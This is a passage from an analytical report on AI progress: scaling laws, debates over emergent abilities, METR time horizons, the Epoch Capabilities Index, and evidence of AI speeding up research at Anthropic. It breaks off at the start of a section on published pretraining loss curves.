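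For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the data, but Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the first rule gives a network about 170 times larger trained on 6 times the text, and the second gives 32 times as much of each. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the difference partly to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the adjustments to a network shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule suited to their length. Most of their models were also very small.

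DeepMind then tested the new rule. It had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide variety of tasks. So although the 2020 curves were smooth over a huge range, developers who followed them built networks too large for their data.

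Forecasts of loss itself have been accurate, even outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law to models of particle physics data and used it to predict the loss of five later models, with up to 113 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The largest error was 0.66%.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

Like Branwen, Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth decline in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. Two years later, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of apparent examples. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores.

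In arithmetic, for example, models of the GPT-3 family scored close to zero on problems such as adding three-digit numbers over several powers of ten of compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models improved sharply only at 10²³. Some techniques also began to help only at a certain scale. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering made little difference on mathematical word problems for models trained with fewer than about 10²³ operations.

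The threshold for a given ability can change. Wei and colleagues noted that better data could lower it. In one experiment, training on written instructions made models of up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks and helped only much larger ones. But other researchers soon got a similar method to work in smaller models of a different design.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each right with probability p, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰:

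| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When a task has ten independent steps that must all be right, raising a model's accuracy per step from 50% to 80% adds 11 percentage points to its score, while the smaller rise from 80% to 95% adds 49. The early progress is even harder to see on tests with few tasks. On a test of 100 such tasks, a model that gets half of its steps right has a 91% chance of scoring zero.

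Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models of four sizes. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, arithmetic improved steadily with size. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. Many of the claimed examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. They found that more than 92% of the sudden abilities there appeared under just two kinds of scoring, one that gave credit only for an exact match and one that gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first. With LaMDA, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared once the score reflected the probability the model gave the right option.

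The jumps still matter, even though scoring explains them. For someone who needs a ten-step job done, a modest improvement in each step turns a useless system into a useful one, as the right-hand column of the table shows. But a forecaster who measures single steps can predict the change. The scoring explanation therefore answers the claim that new abilities are unpredictable better than it answers the claim that they arrive quickly.

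*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that some breakthroughs remain under smoother scoring, and offers a different explanation. Networks start training from random numbers, and the experiments repeated the same training with different starting numbers. Some runs showed a sudden jump as models grew, and others a steady rise. The probability of a breakthrough changed continuously with size. If one run in ten learns a skill at one size and six in ten at the next, the average is smooth, but a developer who can afford only one large run will see either a sudden jump or no gain. The evidence comes from toy models and partly retrained language models, because repeating large runs costs too much.

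### How well compute predicts benchmark scores

Developers usually forecast a score in two steps, from compute to loss and from loss to score. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual second step:

score = a × σ(b × (L − l₀)) + c

L is the loss on the benchmark's own questions, σ is an S-curve between 0 and 1, and a, b, c and l₀ are fitted constants. The constants for one model and benchmark do not carry over to another, so each forecast needs its own set of small models.

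*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier experiment and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, followed no trend or were too noisy to interpret. Small changes in the set-up also affected the results. A test of common sense gave an irregular curve in one laboratory's experiments and a smooth one in another's, which differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

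The 39% is a strict count. Lourie and colleagues asked whether scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task with a clear S-curve counted as irregular. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, allowed for that shape and left out loss altogether, because errors in the two steps add up. They used

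−log Q = A / C^α

where Q is the share of correct answers, after correcting for guessing, C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. With an invented α of 0.2, a model that scores 30% would score 47% with ten times the compute and 62% with a hundred times. Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, fitted this to models with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted larger ones on 12 benchmarks. The average error was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics. This is an encouraging result over a short distance, since the largest model had only 6.7 times as much compute as the fitted ones. They also left small models that scored within 5 points of chance out of the fit.

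That omission matters because, as Erdil pointed out, there is no trend to extend on tasks where models score zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) created a trend by giving models part of a worked solution, such as its first 30% or a random half of its words. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, models in the paper's main series scored close to zero without help until about 10²² operations. With half the words visible, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upward scored above 7%.

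More help and more compute had similar effects, so one S-curve could describe both. The researchers fitted that curve to small models at every level of help, then set the help to zero. In one version, a stronger model that had the solution helped by influencing the choice of each word. Using models of at most 10²⁰ operations, this version predicted a score within 3 points of the actual 25.9% for a model with a thousand times more compute. An ordinary fit to the same models predicted a score 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

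This weakens the case that sudden abilities are unpredictable in principle. But the method only works when someone already has a correct solution to give hints from, so it can't be used on problems that nobody has solved.

Performance on a single task is harder to forecast than an average across tasks, because on some tasks it levels off or gets worse as models grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to forecast single-task performance from the losses on individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, the network beat the usual S-curve method by 44%. This is evidence that performance is predictable, but hardly evidence that it follows a simple law, since the network works by having learned many different curve shapes.

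### When the recipe changes

All of these experiments hold the recipe fixed or nearly so. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead looks at thousands of models from many developers. For each amount of pretraining compute, the researchers estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceeded. They fitted an S-curve to these scores in one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within about 2 points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve with the same pretraining compute.

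Better post-training is a likely reason, since base models were already close to the line on a test of knowledge but far below it in mathematics. Compute therefore predicted the best available score well on some tasks, but less well over time on others. The comparisons between periods cover only mid-2022 to March 2025, when most developers used similar designs. Zhang and colleagues note that a truly new recipe could move the line on any task.

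Some algorithmic improvements also help more at larger scale. A new algorithm's compute-equivalent gain is how many times more compute the old algorithm would need to match it. Suppose the old algorithm's avoidable loss, meaning loss above the unavoidable E, falls as C^(−0.05) and the new one's as C^(−0.06), in units where the two are equal at C = 1. To match the new algorithm at compute C, the old one needs C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2. The gain is therefore C^0.2, which rises from 10 at C = 10⁵ to 100 at C = 10¹⁰ with no further change to the algorithm.

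Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, the older networks they replaced in language work from 2017, grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the two curves to the compute levels of 2017 gives a gain of about 77-fold. Most other changes they tested, such as new ways of marking word order, gave less than a twofold gain, which was about the same at every size.

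They then added up the gains at the compute levels of 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers, scaled by the 2020 rule | 352 times |
| The 2020 rule to the 2022 rule for dividing compute | 3.7 times |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 times |
| Together | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two rows make up 88% of the total. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress in algorithms comes in occasional large steps separated by long periods of small refinements.

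The largest step, a 77-fold gain, equals about three years of growth in the compute behind notable models, which has risen about 4.1-fold a year (log 77 / log 4.1 ≈ 3). Even if the whole gain had arrived in a single day in 2017, it would have fallen well short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts requires to call a jump in other technologies substantial. The lasting effect was a steeper curve, so the advantage grew from 77-fold to several hundredfold as developers added compute.

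These numbers are uncertain because the largest network in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures extrapolate its curve over several powers of ten of compute. The two big changes still accounted for most of the progress when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25%. But *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which estimated a 22,000-fold gain over a similar period from published results, found little evidence that exponents had changed. That study covered models of realistic size, but its comparison was less well controlled than Gundlach and colleagues'.

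If they are right, small experiments can miss the next important recipe, because at small scale it may do only slightly better than existing recipes, or even worse. The measured pace of progress would also depend on the baseline. In their example, a series of ever larger transformers of a recent type becomes 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so it shows no progress by that measure.

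### If compute stopped growing

Because the gains from some algorithms depend on scale, part of what looks like progress in algorithms may be a side effect of growing compute, and would stop if compute stopped growing. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this effect with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the new algorithms seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company should train a model with the new algorithms using only 10²⁵ operations. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match that model, the new ones are 2.5 times as efficient.

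The correction is small here because compute only tripled between the two measurements. It would be much larger for an algorithm discovered years ago and measured after compute had grown a thousandfold. Davidson guesses that AI companies compare algorithms every few months, and concludes that their estimates are only slightly too high. The companies could settle this by publishing the comparison.

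*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also raises the possibility that researchers found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work at a fixed size. Past data cannot show how many they would find, since compute was growing throughout.

### Better data or better models

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tried to separate the effects of model design and training text in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model design and a public collection of text. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the text from pages recommended by Reddit users to carefully filtered copies of much of the web. They trained models with different combinations of design and text, using up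 to 10¹⁹ operations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not compare losses, because a model's loss depends on which text it learned from.

At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over six years, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, which means efficiency nearly doubled every year. Gundlach and colleagues had estimated the gain from better data at threefold or less, and left it out of their total because they considered it too uncertain.

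The share credited to data could be too high for several reasons. GPT-3 used 30,000 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, and Patel and Han expect careful selection of text to matter most for small networks, which have little capacity to spare for useless text. Much research on model design was also meant to keep very large runs from failing, which doesn't help small ones. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions, and some filters select text by how much it improves a model's performance, so the newer collections may suit such tests particularly well.

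Even so, the experiment shows that the choice of training text matters as well as the number of tokens. Hoffmann's D doesn't capture this, because it counts a page of spam and a page of a textbook equally. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) also found that the choice of data matters. Models' losses on different texts were related by smooth curves, and the pretraining data had the most influence on which curve a model followed. If past gains came largely from selecting better text, they could slow once developers have picked out the best of what exists, unless AI-written text can take its place, which Patel and Han did not test.

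### From smooth curves to general intelligence

A smooth scaling curve for one training recipe is strong evidence about the next, somewhat larger model built the same way, but much weaker evidence about progress over a decade, because developers will change the recipe many times. Researchers could have found an excellent scaling law for LSTMs in 2016 and still been unable to predict transformers from it. Testing whether progress stays smooth through such changes requires records over time, such as developers' own loss curves and indexes that combine many benchmarks.

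No point in these formulas corresponds to human-level general intelligence. Hoffmann's E is the loss of a perfect predictor of text, but the formula doesn't show what such a predictor could do or how close to E a model's loss must be for the model to match a person. Benchmark curves end at 100%, but that score covers only the skills the benchmark tests. A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more valuable product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI discontinued although its technical improvements were in line with scaling laws.

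A model's failure at one size is equally weak evidence that more scale would not be sufficient. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its design was the problem and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same kind of design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. More scale was sufficient for that task, but nobody could have known this from GPT-3's score.

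## Capability measures of frontier models since 2019

Scaling experiments hold the training method fixed, but the companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their day, keep changing theirs. To see whether capability has risen steadily through those changes, researchers need to measure models released years apart on one scale. A single benchmark rarely provides one, because the newest models get nearly everything right on tests easy enough for older models to score above zero.

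Two scales avoid this problem. METR, a research nonprofit, rates tasks by how long they take a person. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks. Both scales provide evidence about continuation and smoothness, but little about sufficiency, because neither has a point that marks human-level general intelligence.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR. They worked in three steps:

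1. Skilled professionals did the tasks against the clock. Each task's rating is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a rating of two hours. Where no human times existed, researchers estimated them.
2. AI agents tried the same tasks, about eight times each. An agent is a model with tools, for example the ability to run the code it writes.
3. For each agent, the researchers fitted an S-curve that relates its success rate to the human time.

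The 170 tasks came mostly from software and machine learning. In one that takes a person three seconds, the agent picks out which of four files is a shell script. Finding a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours. The fitted curve is

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where σ is the S-curve between 0 and 1, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are constants fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In METR's data, the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the one for 50%. If it is exactly five times shorter, the curve for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025 with a horizon of 110 minutes, looks like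 this:

| Human time for the task | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 22 minutes | 110 minutes | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 98% | 89% | 80% | 50% | 22% |

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the time an AI can work unattended. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Success rates also vary a lot between tasks near the 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

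### The trend in time horizons

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From then to early 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240), a 3.3-fold increase each year. Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 lay above this trend and suggested that progress might have sped up in 2024.

Later measurements gave similar results. Greenblatt (2025) calculated separate rates for 2024 and for 2025 up to August in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. In early 2026, METR re-estimated the horizons with a larger set of tasks and found an even steeper recent trend.

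| Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2024 (Greenblatt) | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 (Greenblatt) | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| 2024 and 2025, larger set of tasks | about 3.5 months | 10 to 11 times |

The growth rate therefore changed a good deal, but there were no leaps of the kind AI Impacts looked for in other technologies. Greenblatt had thought a large increase in reinforcement learning could plausibly push the horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but saw no very large jump. One of the biggest steps came in February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with a horizon of about 12 hours, up from about 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 ten weeks earlier. That increase of 1.26 doublings would have taken almost nine months at the original pace, so the model was about six months ahead of the original trend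 and two months ahead of the faster recent one.

This is weaker evidence of smoothness than it may seem. To count as "substantial" in AI Impacts' survey, a jump must equal ten years of earlier progress. At one doubling every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply the horizon by more than 100,000, so even a surprisingly capable new model will be only months ahead of the trend.

### Why METR's chart stopped in May 2026

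METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its time-horizon chart on May 8, 2026, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It then added no more models for months, because the newest ones were solving nearly all of its tasks. To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to 50%, researchers need many tasks both shorter and longer than that length. METR had few very long tasks, and often had only estimates of how long they would take a person.

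The problem was already visible in February. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 3.6 doublings above the lower, or about two years of progress at the original pace. With error bars that wide, a chart cannot show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

METR returned to the question on November 20 with harder tasks. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that calls for judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests of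 AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### How the ECI joins many benchmarks

The ECI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare people who have sat different tests. It assumes that each model has one level of ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

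On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 scores 50%, one at 150 scores 88% and one at 130 scores 12%. A model at 180 would score 99.97%, and a slightly higher or lower ability would barely change that score. Each benchmark can therefore rank models only within a limited range, but other benchmarks cover other ranges, and many models have scores on several of them. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores at once. This can place GPT-4 and a model from 2026 on one scale even if no single test separates them well.

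The units of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a model at 165 is not 10% more capable than GPT-5. Equal steps on the scale represent equal gains in capability only if the assumed S-curve relating capability to score is right for every benchmark. A straight-line trend in the ECI thus depends partly on a modelling choice, as it does in Elo ratings. The ECI is still useful for checking whether the pace of progress has changed, if the mix of tests has not changed too much.

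By this measure, progress sped up in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. The best models without such training had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI calculates from data up to mid-August 2026 that the best reasoning models have since improved by 14 points a year.

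Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models began nearly 5 points above the older line in September 2024, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate. The steeper slope added more, widening the gap to 18 points by June 2026, or almost three years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts found the same pattern in land speed records and book production, where a jump marked the start of faster growth.

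Since then the index has risen very evenly. Thirteen reasoning models have set new records, all within 2.2 points of the straight line, or about two months of progress. They are close to the line partly because Epoch AI fitted it to those same models. From the release of Claude Fable 5 in June until mid-August, no new model beat its score of 162.5, while the line rose to 164.5. A two-month pause is too short to count as a slowdown.

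### A test for acceleration on four measures

A bend in a chart can be an accident of which models someone plots. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for this by testing how well different curves would have predicted later models. The researchers fitted eight curves to the data up to a certain date, measured their errors over the next six months, added one more observation and repeated the exercise. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. They applied the test to four measures:

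| Measure | What it combines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | Sped up |
| METR's time horizon, on a logarithmic scale | Software tasks | Sped up |
| Mathematics index | Several mathematics benchmarks | Sped up |
| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning problems | Steady |

On the three measures that sped up, the best forecasts came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others. The line for reasoning models started higher and was two to three times as steep. But several continuously accelerating curves did almost as well. Two straight lines imply that progress sped up once and then continued at a constant rate, while an accelerating curve such as a hyperbola implies that progress will keep speeding up until the formula breaks down.

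The three measures also overlap, since they rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. They are therefore not three independent confirmations that AI in general sped up. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not prepared models for these conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

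### Explanations for the faster pace

The timing of the speedup suggests that reasoning training caused it. This training relies on reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can grade the result, and those are the areas where progress clearly sped up. Epoch AI warns that several things changed within the same few months: developers did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out long chains of reasoning, and users let them use more compute on each answer. The data cannot separate their effects.

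If reinforcement learning is the main cause, the fast pace may be temporary. When reinforcement learning used a tiny share of a developer's compute, the developer could multiply that share by ten at little cost. Once the share is large, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total compute. Progress would then slow toward its earlier rate, but from a higher level of capability. The ECI showed no clear sign of this by the summer of 2026. This explanation also complicates the case for scaling, because if a new stage of training produced the steeper line, the line is evidence that AI progress continues when developers change their training methods, which is a different claim from the scaling conjecture.

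Some of the bend may come from the benchmarks. Around 2024, researchers published many new ones that require long chains of reasoning. If these separate reasoning models more sharply than older benchmarks separated earlier models, the same real progress will produce a steeper line. The ECI's slopes are meant to correct for this, but they do so only if scores on every benchmark follow the same shape of curve.

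AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), has an unusual limitation, which is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the main findings:

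- Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.
- On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9.
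- With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4.
- METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, but thinks other causes probably contributed to its beginning in late 2025.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is more confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which it defines as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study.

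METR drew a steeper line, but other readers saw a jump at Claude Mythos, which was far ahead of Anthropic's earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace before or after, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, combines the two readings by redrawing the graph with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, which also fits the points well. With so few models, it is hard to tell a jump from a change in slope. The difference matters because a larger model produces a jump once, while AI that speeds up research should keep making the line steeper.

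The blogger nostalgebraist has proposed a less dramatic account, in which each lab sped up once, at different times. Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. The table shows how many points each developer's best score rose in the year up to mid-August:

| Developer | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.9 | 21.0 | 11.7 |
| Google | 12.5 | 18.7 | 11.3 |
| Anthropic | 8.9 | 14.4 | 18.0 |

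OpenAI and Google gained most in the year when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic gained most a year later, as nostalgebraist's account predicts. This could also explain why METR's estimate drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers are included. METR itself suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. The comparison of yearly gains is only suggestive, because individual scores are uncertain by about 3 points either way. Anthropic's gains also rose in both years, as they would if its progress were speeding up continuously. Google's last figure is probably too low, since it comes from one of the company's smaller models.

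The growth in AI-written code does not show which account is right. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, argues that this implies coding agents alone make individual researchers there more than twice as productive. But the company as a whole speeds up by less than that if researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

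### Whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress

On METR's chart, each doubling of the time horizon counts as the same amount of progress. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian tested this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), using METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. In METR's formula, a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a curve that could bend to fit the data, provided that longer tasks never became easier on average. Their version predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did.

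For an AI, a typical half-hour task in the set is hardly more difficult than a typical two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes and o3's was 110, so part of the frontier's growth between 2023 and early 2025 was in this easier range.

This finding does not explain away the later speed-up, because the models of late 2025 and 2026 made their gains above 30 minutes. In that range, difficulty again rises almost in a straight line with the logarithm of time, so each doubling takes more ability than in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they object to reading the same meaning into every part of the curve.

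The human times are also uncertain. When METR timed people fixing its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI results matched the contractors' times. An AI with a two-hour horizon can therefore do what a newcomer does in two hours, which may take someone who knows the project ten minutes.

Errors in the human task times shift METR's trend line up or down more than they change its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but plausible errors in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested. In that case the long tasks are harder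 than their ratings suggest, and the doubling time could change too.

### Benchmarks compared with work inside the companies

A larger doubt is whether progress on well-defined tasks carries over to ordinary work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones for "messiness", using 16 features such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, but their rate of improvement was similar to that on less messy tasks. METR also reported that when recent agents' code changes passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests, the programs' maintainers would still have rejected about half of them.

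*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's measure with figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use among their own staff. Naam estimated METR-style horizons for the same models from their ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimate was 33 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. For the best model available by September 1, Naam estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply that the models reliably handled real research tasks of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

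The 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work is about five doublings. If the gap stayed constant, real work would reach today's benchmark level in about three years at the old pace, or a year and a half at the recent one. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than it would have if it had followed METR's trend. If that continues, the benchmark trend overstates the pace of useful progress as well as its level.

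The comparison has weak points. METR had not measured most of these models, so Naam is comparing company data with an extrapolation. Four months is also a short time to establish a growth rate. Critics told Naam that some of the tasks employees give to AI may be impossible. If 15% are impossible, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach the 80% threshold, and if more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach it. Even so, a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, and the direction agrees with METR's own findings on messy work and judgment.

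### How steady gains can produce a sudden run of proofs

Real results could also outrun the indexes. In the earlier example of a ten-step task, a small gain in each step became a large jump in the score. Repeated attempts make such a jump much larger when someone can check the answer. Suppose a proof needs 50 steps, each of which a model gets right with probability p, and the developer lets it try 500 times:

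| Chance of getting one step right | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance that at least one of 500 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 0.7% |
| 85% | 0.03% | 14% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 92% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how a problem can go from almost hopeless to almost certain to be solved while each step improves only modestly. If many open problems are of similar difficulty, models will solve them at about the same time. An index based on one attempt at each problem could miss the change, because a single attempt still succeeds only 0.5% of the time in the last row.

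A run of solved problems would not prove that ability had jumped, or even risen, because developers might be using far more compute on famous problems than before. The public ECI also excludes companies' unreleased models, so it could lag behind the models that produce such results.

Such bursts are especially likely in mathematics because software can check a proof. A developer can generate 500 attempts, discard the failures and need only one success. This method does not work for finding a sound business plan or a good research direction, because choosing the best of 500 proposals takes the kind of judgment at which METR found models weak.

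## The pretraining loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Capability indexes depend on which tests go into them and on how developers train a model after pretraining. Pretraining loss is unaffected by that later training, and scaling laws describe how it changes with scale. Until late 2026, the leading companies kept their loss figures secret, so outsiders knew how loss behaves in experiments with a fixed training recipe but not how it had behaved in frontier models, whose recipes keep changing. OpenAI and Anthropic then released their records within two weeks of each other. These records are the most direct test so far of whether loss falls smoothly over calendar time.

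### What OpenAI published

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on November 22 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the log-perplexity of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested them on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Log-perplexity is loss in nats. A log-perplexity of 0.91 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.91), or 40%.

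Pachocki argues that pretraining loss tracks intelligence because most of modern AI rests on training a program to compress a huge body of data. Compressing and predicting are equivalent, since a token that the model expected with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store. In Pachocki's view, other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that this training creates. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

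GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where a model typically gives the right token a probability of one half. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports Yudkowsky's point about the chart that nobody had said in advance that new mathematics would arrive at 0.76. In 2020, Branwen had admitted much the same gap between loss and abilities.

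### Seven times faster since February 2026

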